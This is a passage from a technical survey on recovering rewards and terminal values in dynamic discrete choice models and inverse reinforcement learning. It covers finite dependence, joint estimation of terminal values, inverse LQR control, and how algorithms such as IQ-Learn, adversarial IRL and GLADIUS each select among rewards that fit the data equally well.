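Suppose the reward of defaulting rises by c in every state. Before the final month, adding (1 − γ)c to the rewards of the other actions leaves the borrower's choices unchanged. A borrower who carries on can still default next month, so next month's value also rises by c, which adds the remaining γc to the value of carrying on now. In the final month there is no next month, so the other rewards must rise by the full c. With a monthly discount factor of 0.993 and c = 1, the adjustment is 0.007 in every earlier month and 1 in the last. If the reward function is the same in all months, only c = 0 satisfies both requirements, so an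 observer who sees the final month can tell how rewarding default is.

The same argument applies if c varies with the state. Then c could go undetected only if its expected value next month were zero for every current state and continuing action of the borrower.

The theorem assumes that rewards in the final month equal those in earlier months, although any other exactly known relationship would do. In Bajari and colleagues' simulations, for example, the reward for paying or prepaying is higher by 2 in the final month, and the researcher knows this figure. This known bonus plays the same role as the known terminal reward in the section on finite horizons. The value of defaulting must also not depend on later decisions within the model, though it may summarise the borrower's separate future after foreclosure. A dataset that stops five years into a 30-year loan contains none of the final choices,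 so the observer must again assume what default is worth.

### Estimators built on finite dependence

Researchers also use finite dependence to make estimation easier. *Linear IV Regression Estimators for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2018) turns estimation into an ordinary regression. For the machine, the left-hand side would be this month's log odds of keeping a worn machine plus γ times the log ratio of next month's replacement rates. This sum equals the difference in reward plus a surprise, because next month's rates reflect news the operator did not have this month. If the operator's expectations are right on average, the surprises average out over many months.

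The observer therefore doesn't need a model of how steel prices or government policy will develop, but needs enough data to estimate the choice frequencies separately for each month. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that if the reward has a known form with a few unknown parameters, the route need not repeat a single action. The same parameters then appear all along the route, and the observer can estimate them instead of assuming that the rewards cancel. Forecasting behaviour under a new policy usually requires the model of the future again.

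Hao and Kasahara (2024), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with 2-period Finite*, let the weights depend on both the current and the next state. They argue that most models with finitely many states and random transitions that depend on the action then have two-period dependence, and their numerical search brings the remaining gap between the two routes close to zero. This speeds up the estimation of a few parameters but helps much less with an unrestricted reward, because the weights typically involve several actions in many states, and the observer would have to know the rewards of all those actions.

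Finite dependence also limits how many discount factors can fit the data. Abbring and Daljord prove that if repeating the reference action cancels the effects of the relevant choices within ρ periods, at most ρ values of γ are possible. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete* (2025) extends this to routes that start from different states as well as different actions.

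For problems with finite dependence, *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) recommends an algorithm that repeatedly solves an equation linking neighbouring periods. Each round shrinks the error to less than γ times its previous size. The choice of algorithm matters little when γ is as low as 0.8, but more for patient agents. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) describes estimators that rely on finite dependence as special-purpose tools because they work only where the transitions have the right structure.

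## Estimating terminal values together with rewards

Finite dependence cannot be used to work out why a 24-year-old takes a badly paid job, because no action erases experience. Comparing work this year with work next year only relates one year's unknown reward to the next year's, and this continues until the survey ends. An observer can instead treat the terminal value as another unknown and estimate it together with the rewards.

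The observer needs to estimate terminal values together with rewards only if the data stop before the agent's horizon and no action with a known reward cancels the effect of today's choice within the recorded periods. The periods after the data end must also matter after discounting, and the agent's actions must lead to end states of different value. The five-year survey meets all these conditions. Monthly records covering 30 years would not, at least for the early months, because with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 the value at the end has a weight of less than 3 per cent in the first month's choice. Chou, Ridder and Shi (2024), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, note that cutting off a simulation after a long horizon does almost no harm, unlike cutting it off where a short panel ends.

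Economists have long used polynomials to approximate future values. Keane and Wolpin (1994) simulated future values at a sample of states and interpolated between them to solve large models more quickly. Geweke and Keane (2000) approximated future values with a polynomial without solving the agent's decision problem. Both found in simulations that the approximation worked well in their settings. Chou and colleagues add an analysis of when such an approximation leaves only one possible reward.

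### A terminal value with unknown weights

Let the agent choose between actions 0 and 1, and let x be a list of numbers that describe the state, including a constant. Chou and colleagues assume that the reward in each period is a weighted sum of these numbers:

r_t(s,0) = b_t · x

r_t(s,1) = (b_t + c_t) · x

The list can include squares and other functions of the state variables, and the weights can change from period to period. The state s may also contain excluded variables, which do not appear in x. If T is the last observed period, the value of being in state s at the start of that period is assumed to be

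V_T(s) = w₁q₁(s) + … + w_Lq_L(s)

The analyst chooses the functions q, such as powers and products of the state variables, and the data have to determine the weights w. This terminal value includes the reward of period T itself, unlike the V_{T+1} of the previous two sections.

Write ΔE[ f | s ] for the amount by which action 1 raises the expected value of a later quantity f compared with action 0. With λ = 1, the log odds of action 1 in the second-to-last period are

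log( π(1|s) / π(0|s) ) = c_{T−1} · x + γ · ( w₁ΔE[ q₁(s_T) | s ] + … + w_LΔE[ q_L(s_T) | s ] )

The observer knows γ and can estimate every other term except c and w. The equation therefore works like a regression of the log odds on the current state and the choice's effects on the final state.

Two periods of data can be enough, as the machine with occasional hard jobs shows. Let c be the advantage of keeping a new machine over replacing it, and let e be the amount by which wear reduces that advantage. The terminal value needs only one weight, the amount D by which a new machine is worth more than a worn one in the second period. (The next job does not depend on the operator's choice, so it drops out.)

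| Machine and job in the first period | Log odds of keeping | Extra chance of a worn machine next period if the operator keeps | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, ordinary job | 1.386 | 0.5 | c − 0.45D = 1.386 |
| New, hard job | 1.089 | 0.8 | c − 0.72D = 1.089 |
| Worn | −0.405 | 1 | c − e − 0.9D = −0.405 |

The first two equations give D = 1.10 and c = 1.88, and the third then gives e = 1.30. These are the true values for the operator whose reward for replacing is zero. Without hard jobs, the second row would disappear, leaving two equations in three unknowns.

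With more than two periods, the earlier choices also depend on the rewards in between. For period t, the log odds equal

c_t · x + Σ γ^{τ−t} ΔE[ b_τ · x_τ + π_τ(1|s_τ) c_τ · x_τ + H_τ | s ] + γ^{T−t} ΔE[ V_T(s_T) | s ]

where the sum runs over the periods τ from t + 1 to T − 1. The first two terms in the bracket are the average reward in period τ, and H_τ is the entropy of the policy, which equals the agent's average hidden taste for the action it takes. The entropy follows from the choice frequencies, so the equation is still linear in the unknown weights.

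If x contains n numbers and the data cover three periods, there are 3n + L unknown weights. Chou and colleagues derive 4n + 2L equations for them, because the weights c₂ and w affect the choices in both of the first two periods.

### When the equations have one solution

The weights are identified if none of the explanatory variables in these equations is redundant. Chou and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for this. The first is that, in the second-to-last period, the numbers in x and the effects of the choice on the functions q are linearly independent. The second is that, in each earlier period, the numbers in x and the effects of the choice on next period's x are linearly independent.

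These conditions fail for the young workers if experience grows by one for each year of work. Suppose the reward for working depends linearly on experience x, and the terminal value is w₁x + w₂x². Working this year raises that value by w₁ + w₂(2x + 1), which is also linear in x. The observer therefore can't tell whether experienced people work more because they enjoy it more or because another year of experience is worth more to them later. Adding a cubic term would not help separate w₁ and w₂ from the current reward.

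Chou shows that the same problem can arise with random transitions. If the state is a single number and, under each action, its expected next value is a linear function of its current value, an observer can recover only the sum of the state's effect on the current reward and its effect through the future, even if the observer sees the final period of the agent's problem.

Potential shaping explains the effect of the conditions. An observer who does not know the terminal value can add φ_t(s) − γ · E[ φ_{t+1}(s′) | s,a ] to the reward in every period, and φ_T(s) to the terminal value, without changing the agent's behaviour (see the section on finite horizons). This changes the difference between the two actions' rewards by −γΔE[ φ_{t+1}(s′) | s ], so the shaped reward keeps the assumed form only if this change is a weighted sum of the numbers in x.

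In the second-to-last period, the first condition rules this out for every φ_T built from the functions q, except constants. The reward for action 0 then keeps its form only if φ_{T−1} is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The second condition excludes this too, because the expected change in next period's x is not linear in the current x. The argument continues back to the first period. The analyst's assumption that the true reward is linear, rather than any data about the future, rules out the shaped rewards, which are not linear.

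The importance of this assumption depends on how curved the transitions are. Suppose a year of work adds 1, 0.5 and 0.3 units of skill for people with skill 0, 1 and 2. The reward for working minus the reward for staying at home is −0.5 plus 0.2 per unit of skill, a unit of skill is worth 1 at the end of the data, and γ = 0.95. The log odds of working are then 0.45, 0.175 and 0.185 at the three skill levels. An observer who assumes linearity can recover the correct reward and value of skill from these numbers.

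Now suppose the true reward for working at a skill of 1 is higher by 0.05, which makes the reward slightly curved. The observer still finds a perfect fit, but estimates the value of a unit of skill as 0.65 instead of 1 and the beginners' reward for working as −0.17 instead of −0.5. The small curvature in the log odds is the only evidence about the future, so the observer attributes all of that curvature to future value.

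An excluded variable gives firmer evidence because the observer can compare people with the same current reward but different prospects. Chou and colleagues say that excluded variables are only auxiliary in their method, since curved transitions can satisfy the conditions without them. As the example shows, relying on curvature instead makes the result depend heavily on the exact form of the reward.

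As with the margarine prices earlier, an excluded variable helps only if it changes the *effect* of the choice on the future. Chou and colleagues mention the education of a married woman's husband, which predicts his later income but does not affect her current reward once his current income is known. If her job does not affect his later income, his education predicts the same income whether she works or not. His education becomes informative only if the terminal value includes something like the product of her experience and his income, so that the value to her of another year of experience depends on what he will earn.

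### Leaving the terminal value unrestricted

Chou's earlier method assumes that some variables are excluded from the reward, instead of choosing functions for the terminal value. It solves for the value of every state in every period after the first. The smallest example has two binary variables, only one of which affects the reward. This gives four states, so there are eight unknown state values across two later periods. Comparing states that differ only in the excluded variable eliminates the rewards and leaves six equations. If these equations are independent, they determine the state values up to one added constant per period, which doesn't affect behaviour.

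Chou also finds that, in this setting, observing the end of the agent's problem helps to identify only the difference between the two actions' rewards in the final period. If no excluded variable is available, the observer can instead assume that the reward function stays the same while the transition probabilities change over time. This is the comparison across environments described earlier in the report, with different periods of one agent's history serving as the environments.

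A stable reward also lets the newer method work under weaker conditions. With at least three periods of data, the last equation determines c and w if its own condition holds. In the earlier periods, the effects of the choice on the state variables then only have to differ from each other and no longer have to be independent of the current state.

It may also be possible to estimate γ. With three periods of data, the choices in the second period reveal c₂ and the product of γ and the terminal weights. The observer can then calculate how much each first-period choice raises the known part of next period's value, and γ is the coefficient on that amount. This works if the amount is not a weighted sum of the current x and the effects of the choice on next period's x. (The printed equation treats its left-hand side as known although it contains γ. Moving that term to the right gives the version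 here.)

### What stays unidentified

In a short panel, the rewards in the last observed period remain unidentified because V_T combines them with the value of later periods. The method therefore uses the states recorded in period T but not the choices. With a three-year survey, the method can identify the difference between the two actions' rewards in the first two years, and how the reward for action 0 in the second year depends on the state.

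The level of the rewards in the first period is also free, because there is no earlier choice that they could have influenced. Setting the first-period reward for action 0 to any fixed function changes neither the other estimates nor the forecasts. Chou and colleagues rightly call this a real normalisation, unlike setting an action's reward to zero in every period.

Variables that the agent cannot influence, such as age, birthplace or a market price, leave the same ambiguity as the factory's seasons did. We can learn from the data how such a variable changes the difference between the two rewards, but not how it changes the reward for action 0.

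### From records to estimates

Chou and colleagues estimate the weights in three steps. They first estimate the probability of each action in each period as a flexible function of the state. Next, they estimate how the choice in each period changes the average of every later quantity in the equations: the state variables, the same variables multiplied by the choice probabilities, the entropy, and the functions q in the last period. Finally, they put these estimates into the equations and solve for the weights that fit best. The equations are linear, so the last step has an explicit solution.

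The second step replaces the simulated lifetimes of older methods. To see how a choice in year one affects the state in year three, the analyst compares the year-three states of people who started in the same state and chose differently. Their records already include what they did in year two, so the analyst needs no model of the transitions. Chou and colleagues justify this by proving that, under the usual assumptions, earlier observed states don't help predict the next one once the current observed state is known.

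The comparison assumes that hidden tastes do not persist. If people who work this year also have an unrecorded, lasting liking for work, they will have more experience in year three partly for that reason. The analyst would then overstate how much this year's job contributed.

Averages are easier to estimate than whole probability distributions, especially when the state has many variables. But the number of averages grows with the square of the number of periods, so Chou and colleagues expect a smaller advantage when the panel is long or the state has few variables.

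### When the assumed form is only approximate

No finite list of functions is likely to match the true terminal value exactly. Chou and colleagues show that if the functions are powers and products of d continuous state variables, and the true terminal value is smooth enough to be differentiated m times, the resulting bias in the reward weights is at most of order

L^(−m/d)

When m = 3, halving the bound takes twice as many functions with three state variables and four times as many with six. The bound leaves out an unknown constant, so it describes how fast the bias falls but not how large it is in any particular study.

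It also assumes that the equations remain well conditioned, which becomes harder to satisfy as the analyst adds functions. With two periods of data and n possible states, the observer has n log odds to explain, one for each state. An unrestricted terminal value has n − 1 unknown differences, which leaves room for only one reward weight. A more flexible terminal value reduces the approximation error but leaves less information to identify the reward. Longer panels add equations, which eases this conflict, but identification still depends on the form of the reward.

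Chou and colleagues consider the assumed form of the terminal value untestable in general, whereas the analyst can test whether the explanatory variables are linearly independent. A poor fit could still show that the assumed terminal value and the linear reward are not both correct, but a perfect fit does not establish that both are, as the skill example showed.

In a long panel, the analyst can rely mainly on the early periods, as advised earlier. The equation for the first period contains all the reward weights and multiplies the terminal value by γ^{T−1}. With γ = 0.9 and 30 periods, that factor is about 0.05. The analyst can then drop the terminal value from the equations for the first few periods and use those equations to estimate every weight, if the usual independence condition holds. With three periods, the factor is 0.81, so the analyst must keep the terminal value in every equation.

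### The car dealers again

Chou and colleagues tested joint estimation on the artificial car dealers from the section on short panels. A dealer's reward for offering electric vehicles, relative to not offering them, is −0.5 plus 0.2 per unit of charging equipment and 0.1 per unit of staff training.

In the first design, public interest in electric vehicles is an excluded variable. If its level is z, offering the vehicles adds 0.5z to next year's equipment and 0.5z² to next year's training. These two effects are independent of each other and of the dealer's current readiness, so one excluded variable is enough for two state variables. The second design has no excluded variable. The additions are instead a sine and a cosine of combinations of current equipment and training, and the rewards have to be identified from the strong curvature of these functions.

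In the next table, the analyst again does not know that the dealers' problem ends after year three. Joint estimation approximates the value in year three by a polynomial that includes squares and products of the state variables. The table compares this method with the two earlier simulations to year 50, one with flexibly estimated transitions and one with linear transitions. It shows the average error for the first design, with the standard deviation across simulated data sets in brackets.

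| Parameter and true value | Joint estimation | Simulation, flexible transitions | Simulation, linear transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in the advantage of offering, year one: −0.5 | −0.003 (0.136) | −0.019 (0.109) | 0.334 (0.113) |
| Constant in the advantage of offering, year two: −0.5 | 0.017 (0.114) | 0.159 (0.072) | 0.224 (0.071) |
| Reward of equipment when not offering, year two: 0.5 | −0.032 (0.289) | −0.034 (0.128) | 0.002 (0.134) |
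| Reward of training when not offering, year two: 0.4 | 0.036 (0.170) | 0.140 (0.102) | −0.401 (0.100) |

Joint estimation has by far the smallest bias in the year-two constant. The other two methods simulate 47 years beyond the problem's actual end in year three. This causes almost all of the error with flexible transitions, which falls from 0.159 to −0.011 when the analyst knows the true end date. With linear transitions, the error falls only from 0.224 to 0.192, because the analyst has also misspecified how readiness grows.

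Joint estimation has a smaller bias but is less precise. Its estimates of the reward of equipment vary more than twice as much as those from either of the other methods, and their standard deviation of 0.289 is large for a true value of 0.5. A single study could easily produce an estimate near zero.

In the second design, the end date hardly matters for the year-two constant. The average errors are −0.011 for joint estimation, 0.006 with flexible transitions and 0.018 with linear ones. The linear model does much worse on the reward of equipment when not offering the vehicles. It estimates this reward as −0.08 instead of 0.5, while joint estimation is off by only 0.03 on average. Even when the analyst knows the end date, joint estimation underestimates the same reward in year three by 0.23.

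The comparison favours joint estimation in some respects. The true rewards are linear, as the method assumes. Because the dealers' problem ends in year three, the terminal value covers only one year and is a smooth function that a polynomial can approximate closely. The value of 40 more years of work may be much harder to approximate. The other methods have to simulate to year 50 even though the true horizon is three years, and they would look better if the dealers' problem did continue.

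The paper also describes its simulation design inconsistently. The main text describes 1,000 samples of 500 dealers, the table notes give 500 samples of 1,000 dealers, and an appendix describes drawing 250 dealers. The solution to the dealers' problem in the same appendix treats offering electric vehicles as resetting the state, which does not match the transitions in the main text. These inconsistencies make the exact sizes of the errors less certain than the overall pattern.

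Joint estimation has a clearer advantage in speed. For the first design, it took 20 minutes on a desktop computer, while simulation took about two and a half days with flexible transitions and almost two days with linear ones.

### Forecasts from jointly estimated values

An observer who knows the terminal weights can forecast the effect of a temporary change in the transitions, which is usually impossible from a short panel alone. The observer recalculates how each choice would affect the final state under the changed transitions and applies the estimated weights to the result. Chou and colleagues did this for the year in which offering electric vehicles adds less to a dealer's readiness. In the two designs, the average forecasts were −17.2 and −38.3 per cent, against true changes of −19.0 and −39.2 per cent. Both forecasts were closer to the true changes than those of either simulation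 method.

The joint forecasts varied more across data sets, with standard deviations of 6.0 and 7.6 percentage points. In both designs, they had a larger mean squared error than simulation with flexible transitions. For the suspended rebate, where the forecast does not depend on the unseen future, the standard deviations were 0.8 and 1.3 points.

The estimated weights do not help with permanent changes, such as the lasting wage subsidy discussed earlier. Unlike the reward, the terminal value is not a fixed preference, so a change that affects the years beyond the data makes the estimated weights out of date.

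### Running and terminal costs in control

Control engineers study a version of this problem in which the terminal value has a known form. In a linear-quadratic problem, the state changes at a rate that is linear in the current state and the controls. The controller minimises a running cost that is quadratic in the state and the controls, plus a terminal cost that is quadratic in the final state. The value function is then exactly quadratic at every moment, so using a quadratic terminal value introduces no approximation error.

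Consider a cart whose controller sets its speed u. The running cost is qx² + u², where x is the cart's distance from a target, and the terminal cost is hx² at time T. The best speed at time t is −k(t)x, where the gain k(t) satisfies

dk/dt = k² − q, with k(T) = h

An observer who sees the gain k throughout can read h from its final value and calculate q as k² − dk/dt. For example, if q = 1 and h = 0, the gain one unit of time before the end is 0.762 and is falling at a rate of 0.420, so q = 0.580 + 0.420 = 1. If the records stop at that moment, the observer can still recover q, and the value of everything that follows is −0.762x².

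The running cost and terminal value can be recovered together here because the running cost is assumed to contain no product of x and u. Potential shaping with a quadratic function of x would add such a product, so the assumption rules out that shaping.

The ambiguity returns if the controller sets the cart's acceleration instead. The state then consists of the distance x and the speed v. Adding 2mxv to the running cost increases the total cost by m times the change in x² over the trip, whatever the controller does. Subtracting mx² from the terminal cost cancels this, apart from a term that depends only on the starting position. The controller therefore behaves the same under both sets of costs, and both have the standard quadratic form. An observer can't distinguish the two sets with any amount of data unless they know either the running cost or the terminal cost, or restrict the costs further.

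Engineers have therefore looked for restrictions that exclude such cases. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for a unique quadratic cost when time is discrete and the end time is fixed. *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents* (Zhang and Ringh, 2021) recovers the cost from a group of identical agents, even though the observer can't tell which agent is which from one moment to the next.

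*Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the control cost, the running state cost and the terminal state cost as separate unknowns. If the observer knows both state costs, the control cost is unique exactly when no fixed combination of the controls stays at zero throughout. The paper also gives sufficient conditions for recovering both state costs together when the observer knows the control cost.

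Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, also consider an observer who does not know how the system responds to the controls. They assume the terminal cost is a known multiple of the running cost of the state. This rules out the trade-off in the cart example, where shaping changes the xv term of the running cost but the x² term of the terminal cost. They also fix the overall scale of the costs, since doubling all of them leaves behaviour unchanged.

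The state x changes at the rate (A − BK(t))x, where A describes how the system moves on its own, B how it responds to the controls, and K(t) is the matrix of gains. If the gains were constant, the observer would see only the combined matrix A − BK. Because the gains change as the deadline approaches, the observer can separate A from B by comparing different moments. Yu and colleagues prove that the system and the costs are identified if the gains vary enough and if every change in the costs that the restrictions allow would change behaviour.

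They measure both properties with numbers that an observer can estimate from data, and show that errors can grow rapidly as either number approaches zero. For the cart whose speed the controller sets, the gain is 0.9999 five units of time before the end and 0.762 one unit before. Records that stopped five units before the end would show almost no variation in the gain, so an observer who did not know the cart's dynamics would learn little about them.

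A receding-horizon controller never approaches a deadline, because it plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans the same number of steps ahead again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) expresses the candidate costs as solutions of a system of polynomial equations. If there are finitely many solutions, a computer can list them and check whether only one fits. Otherwise, a continuum of costs explains the same actions.

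The paper considers a case in which the observer knows the quadratic costs but not the linear ones, which shift the controller's preferred states and controls. These linear costs change the first action by the same amount in every state. With two controls and four state variables, the observer therefore has two equations for six unknown costs, and watching the controller in more states adds no new equations.

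## What learning algorithms recover

An algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning returns a single reward even when infinitely many fit the data equally well, so its choice depends on something other than the data. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. Given the exact policy and transition probabilities for γ = 0.95, their algorithm adjusted a reward and a value function step by step until the two together reproduced the policy. From six random starting points, the fitting error fell almost to zero, but the algorithm did not recover the true reward. Such a search moves only in directions that improve the fit, so it largely keeps the mixture of present reward and future value it started with. Adding the policy of a second agent with γ = 0.25 resolved the ambiguity, as their theorem on two discount factors predicts.

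Most algorithms select a reward more systematically, but the rule is often hidden in what they optimise.

### Maximum-entropy methods

Maximum-entropy methods look for the most random behaviour that still matches certain statistics of the data. In a common form, the probability of a path through the environment is

P(path) = (1/Z) · p(s₀) · Π p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · exp( Σ r(s_t,a_t) )

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm chooses the reward that makes the recorded paths most likely.

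Cao and colleagues compare this formula with the soft choice rule and conclude that it models the agent as myopic. It implicitly assumes that an action's probability is proportional to exp(r(s,a)), which is true of a forward-looking agent only if every state has the same value. This doesn't worsen the fit, because one candidate reward, the log of the policy, always meets this condition. For the machine, that candidate has D = 0.

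The remark applies to random environments. In a deterministic environment with a deadline and no discounting, the formula is also correct for a forward-looking agent, as explained in the section on finite horizons. With random transitions, the formula overstates the probability of lucky paths, as if the agent could choose the random outcomes. For example, with the reward for replacing set to zero, two decisions remaining and a new machine, the formula implies that a machine the operator keeps stays new 73 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent. To match the recorded transitions, the reward has to make both states equally valuable, which again gives D = 0.

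Maximum causal entropy methods avoid this mistake by modeling the agent as choosing its actions but not their outcomes. They lead to the soft choice rule, so any further restriction on the reward has to come from the features the analyst includes.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The adversarial algorithm of Fu and colleagues trains two programs against each other. One acts in the environment. The other is a classifier, which looks at single transitions and estimates the probability C that they came from the expert and not from the first program. The classifier has a fixed form:

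C(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / ( exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s) )

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the acting program's current policy. The term g is meant to become the reward, and h is meant to absorb any potential shaping. Training alternates between teaching the classifier to tell the two sources apart and teaching the acting program to maximize log(C/(1 − C)) = f − log π(a|s).

If training succeeds completely, the classifier does no better than chance, so C is 1/2 for every transition and f equals the log of the expert's policy, log π. As Kang points out, an observer could get the same information by counting the expert's choices. The algorithm still has to split log π into a reward g and a shaping term. Kang proves that the split is correct, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, the environment is decomposable and training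 reaches an exact equilibrium. If g may also depend on the action, every choice of h gives a valid split in a deterministic environment.

Because transitions are random, keeping a new machine can lead to either state. f must equal log 0.8 in both cases, so h(N) must equal h(W). If g can depend on the action, it must then equal log π plus a constant. The algorithm again returns the candidate with D = 0, which treats the operator as short-sighted. If g depends only on the state, no exact solution exists, because f would be the same for keeping and replacing.

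Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned transition model. This removes the conflict between outcomes. But if g can depend on the action, any h now solves the equations, so the full ambiguity returns.

### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, needs no classifier. It searches over action values Q and computes the reward from them:

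r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[ V_Q(s′) | s,a ]

where V_Q is the smoothed maximum of Q. In Kang's account, the algorithm maximises

average of r_Q − (1 − γ) · average of V_Q(s₀) − η · average of r_Q²/4

The averages of r_Q and its square are taken over the expert's recorded decisions, with later decisions discounted, and the average of V_Q(s₀) is taken over starting states. The positive number η sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards.

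The first two terms sum to the average log probability that Q gives to the expert's choices, so they measure fit. Adding a number c(s) to every action value in a state leaves their sum unchanged. Only the penalty differs between rewards that fit equally well, so the algorithm favours the one with the smallest average square. Kang stresses that this preference is built into the algorithm and does not identify the true reward.

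In the machine example, a weak penalty gives D = −0.20, with a reward of 0.25 for replacing a worn machine and −0.34 for keeping it. This reward implies that the operator values a worn machine slightly more than a new one, but the algorithm selects it only because its numbers are small.

### Fitting choices and a known reward together

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, return to the economists' solution of fixing the reward of a reference action J. They search for the Q that minimises the average over all recorded decisions of

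−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = J] · ( r(s,J) + γ · E[ V_Q(s′) | s,J ] − Q(s,J) )²

where π_Q is the soft choice rule applied to Q, and 1[a = J] is 1 if the agent took the reference action and 0 otherwise. The first term fits the choices, and the second fixes the level of the action values in each state, using the reward r(s,J) that the analyst supplies.

The records show only one next state for each decision, but the formula needs an average over all possible next states. Using the recorded V_Q(s′) in place of this average adds γ² times the variance of V_Q(s′) to the squared error, however much data the analyst has. If keeping the machine is the reference action, the squared error for a new machine grows by 0.81 × D²/4, or about 0.20D², so minimising it pulls D towards zero.

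Kang and colleagues' algorithm, GLADIUS, removes this bias with a second neural network that predicts V_Q(s′) from the current state and action. It subtracts γ² times that network's squared prediction error from the objective. The reward of any action is then Q(s,a) minus γ times the second network's prediction. GLADIUS doesn't need estimates of the transition probabilities, which are very hard to obtain when the state has many variables.

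The test used a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem with γ = 0.95. Maintaining an engine costs 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing it costs 5. Mileage starts at 1, rises by one to four units per period and returns to 1 after a replacement. Each bus runs for 100 periods. The table shows the average percentage error of the estimated rewards, weighted by how often each choice occurs.

| Number of buses | Rust's method | GLADIUS | SAmQ (groups similar states) | IQ-Learn | Copying the choices |
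|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | ran out of memory | 119 | 46 |

Rust's method used the true transition probabilities and correctly assumed that maintenance costs are proportional to mileage, yet GLADIUS did at least as well. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data, which mostly cover low mileages, where their network is very accurate. GLADIUS also had the advantage of starting from the known replacement cost, which Rust's method had to estimate, and 43 per cent of the test decisions in a run with 1,000 buses were replacements.

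The network is less reliable for engines that the manager rarely keeps. With 50 buses, it estimates that maintaining an engine with a mileage of 10 costs 13.7, while Rust's method estimates 9.7 and the true cost is 10. If replacements became more expensive, the manager would keep engines longer, so a forecast for that case would depend on these costs.

IQ-Learn has a large error because it lacks the known replacement cost, which also explains why a hundred times as much data did not help. Kang and colleagues instead attribute the error to action values that violate the equation linking Q, the reward and future value, but Kang's later lecture notes show that IQ-Learn's reward satisfies this equation by construction. IQ-Learn's penalty pulls its reward estimates towards zero, and an estimate of zero for every reward would have an error of 100 per cent. The percentage error also includes any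 constant added to the reward, although such a constant would not affect behaviour here.

In a harder test with 1,000 buses, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. The error of GLADIUS rose to 11 per cent, and that of IQ-Learn to 321 per cent. They also prove that GLADIUS converges to the correct action values, with a statistical error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. However, the proof requires a network with at least as many adjustable weights as there are distinct state-action pairs in the data. Their networks had only two layers of ten units, far too few to meet this condition with the extra variables, so only simulation supports the good results in that test.

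Researchers have often judged these algorithms by how well they imitate an expert, which reveals little about the reward. In the same paper, GLADIUS, IQ-Learn and simple copying all matched the expert perfectly at balancing a pole on a cart.

### One machine, several answers

With unlimited records of the machine's operator, the algorithms would return the following rewards.

| Method | What selects the reward | D | Share of worn machines that a short-sighted operator would keep |
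|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy formula for paths | All states have the same value | 0 | 40% |
| Adversarial, with g depending on the action | Random outcomes force h to be constant | 0 | 40% |
| IQ-Learn with a weak penalty | Smallest average squared reward | −0.20 | 36% |
| GLADIUS, replacing set to zero | The analyst's normalisation | 1.10 | 64% |
| GLADIUS, keeping set to zero | The analyst's normalisation | −1.26 | 18% |

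An engineer can at least argue about the assumptions in the last two rows, because they are about machines, whereas those in the first three rows are by-products of the method.

For some applications, the differences hardly matter. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of drivers' preferences, based on 110 million Google Maps trips. They believe it is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. It recommends routes on the same road network the data came from, so potential shaping would not change which route is best.

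### How the end of an episode acts as a terminal value

Adding a constant to every reward has not changed the optimal policy so far, but it can when an action ends the problem. Suppose a firm trains a maintenance program on the machine's D = 0 candidate and also lets it scrap the machine. All four rewards are negative and the terminal value after scrapping is zero, so the program scraps the machine at once. Adding 2 to every reward while leaving the terminal value at zero gives a candidate that fits the operator's records equally well, but a program trained on it would never scrap the machine.

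*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) first clearly showed that popular imitation algorithms make this assumption implicitly. The paper focused on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also trains a classifier against an acting program but doesn't try to separate reward from shaping. Some versions use −log(1 − C) as the reward, which is never negative, so the program gains by prolonging the episode. Others use log C, which is never positive, so the program gains by ending it early. The algorithm of Fu and colleagues allows both positive and negative rewards, but early in training the classifier easily recognises the program's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the program learns to finish quickly.

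Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the program goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before it finishes. The best classifier then gives C = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, C = 2/3 for the step to the goal and C = 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − C), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. For γ = 0.99, the expert's direct route earns a total of 1.78, and the detour earns 2.44. Going back and forth forever would earn 34.8.

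The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop using a classifier that had learned nothing and returned 1/2 for every transition, so the robot earned the same positive reward at every step until it fell. It reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a program that copied the expert's demonstrations. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

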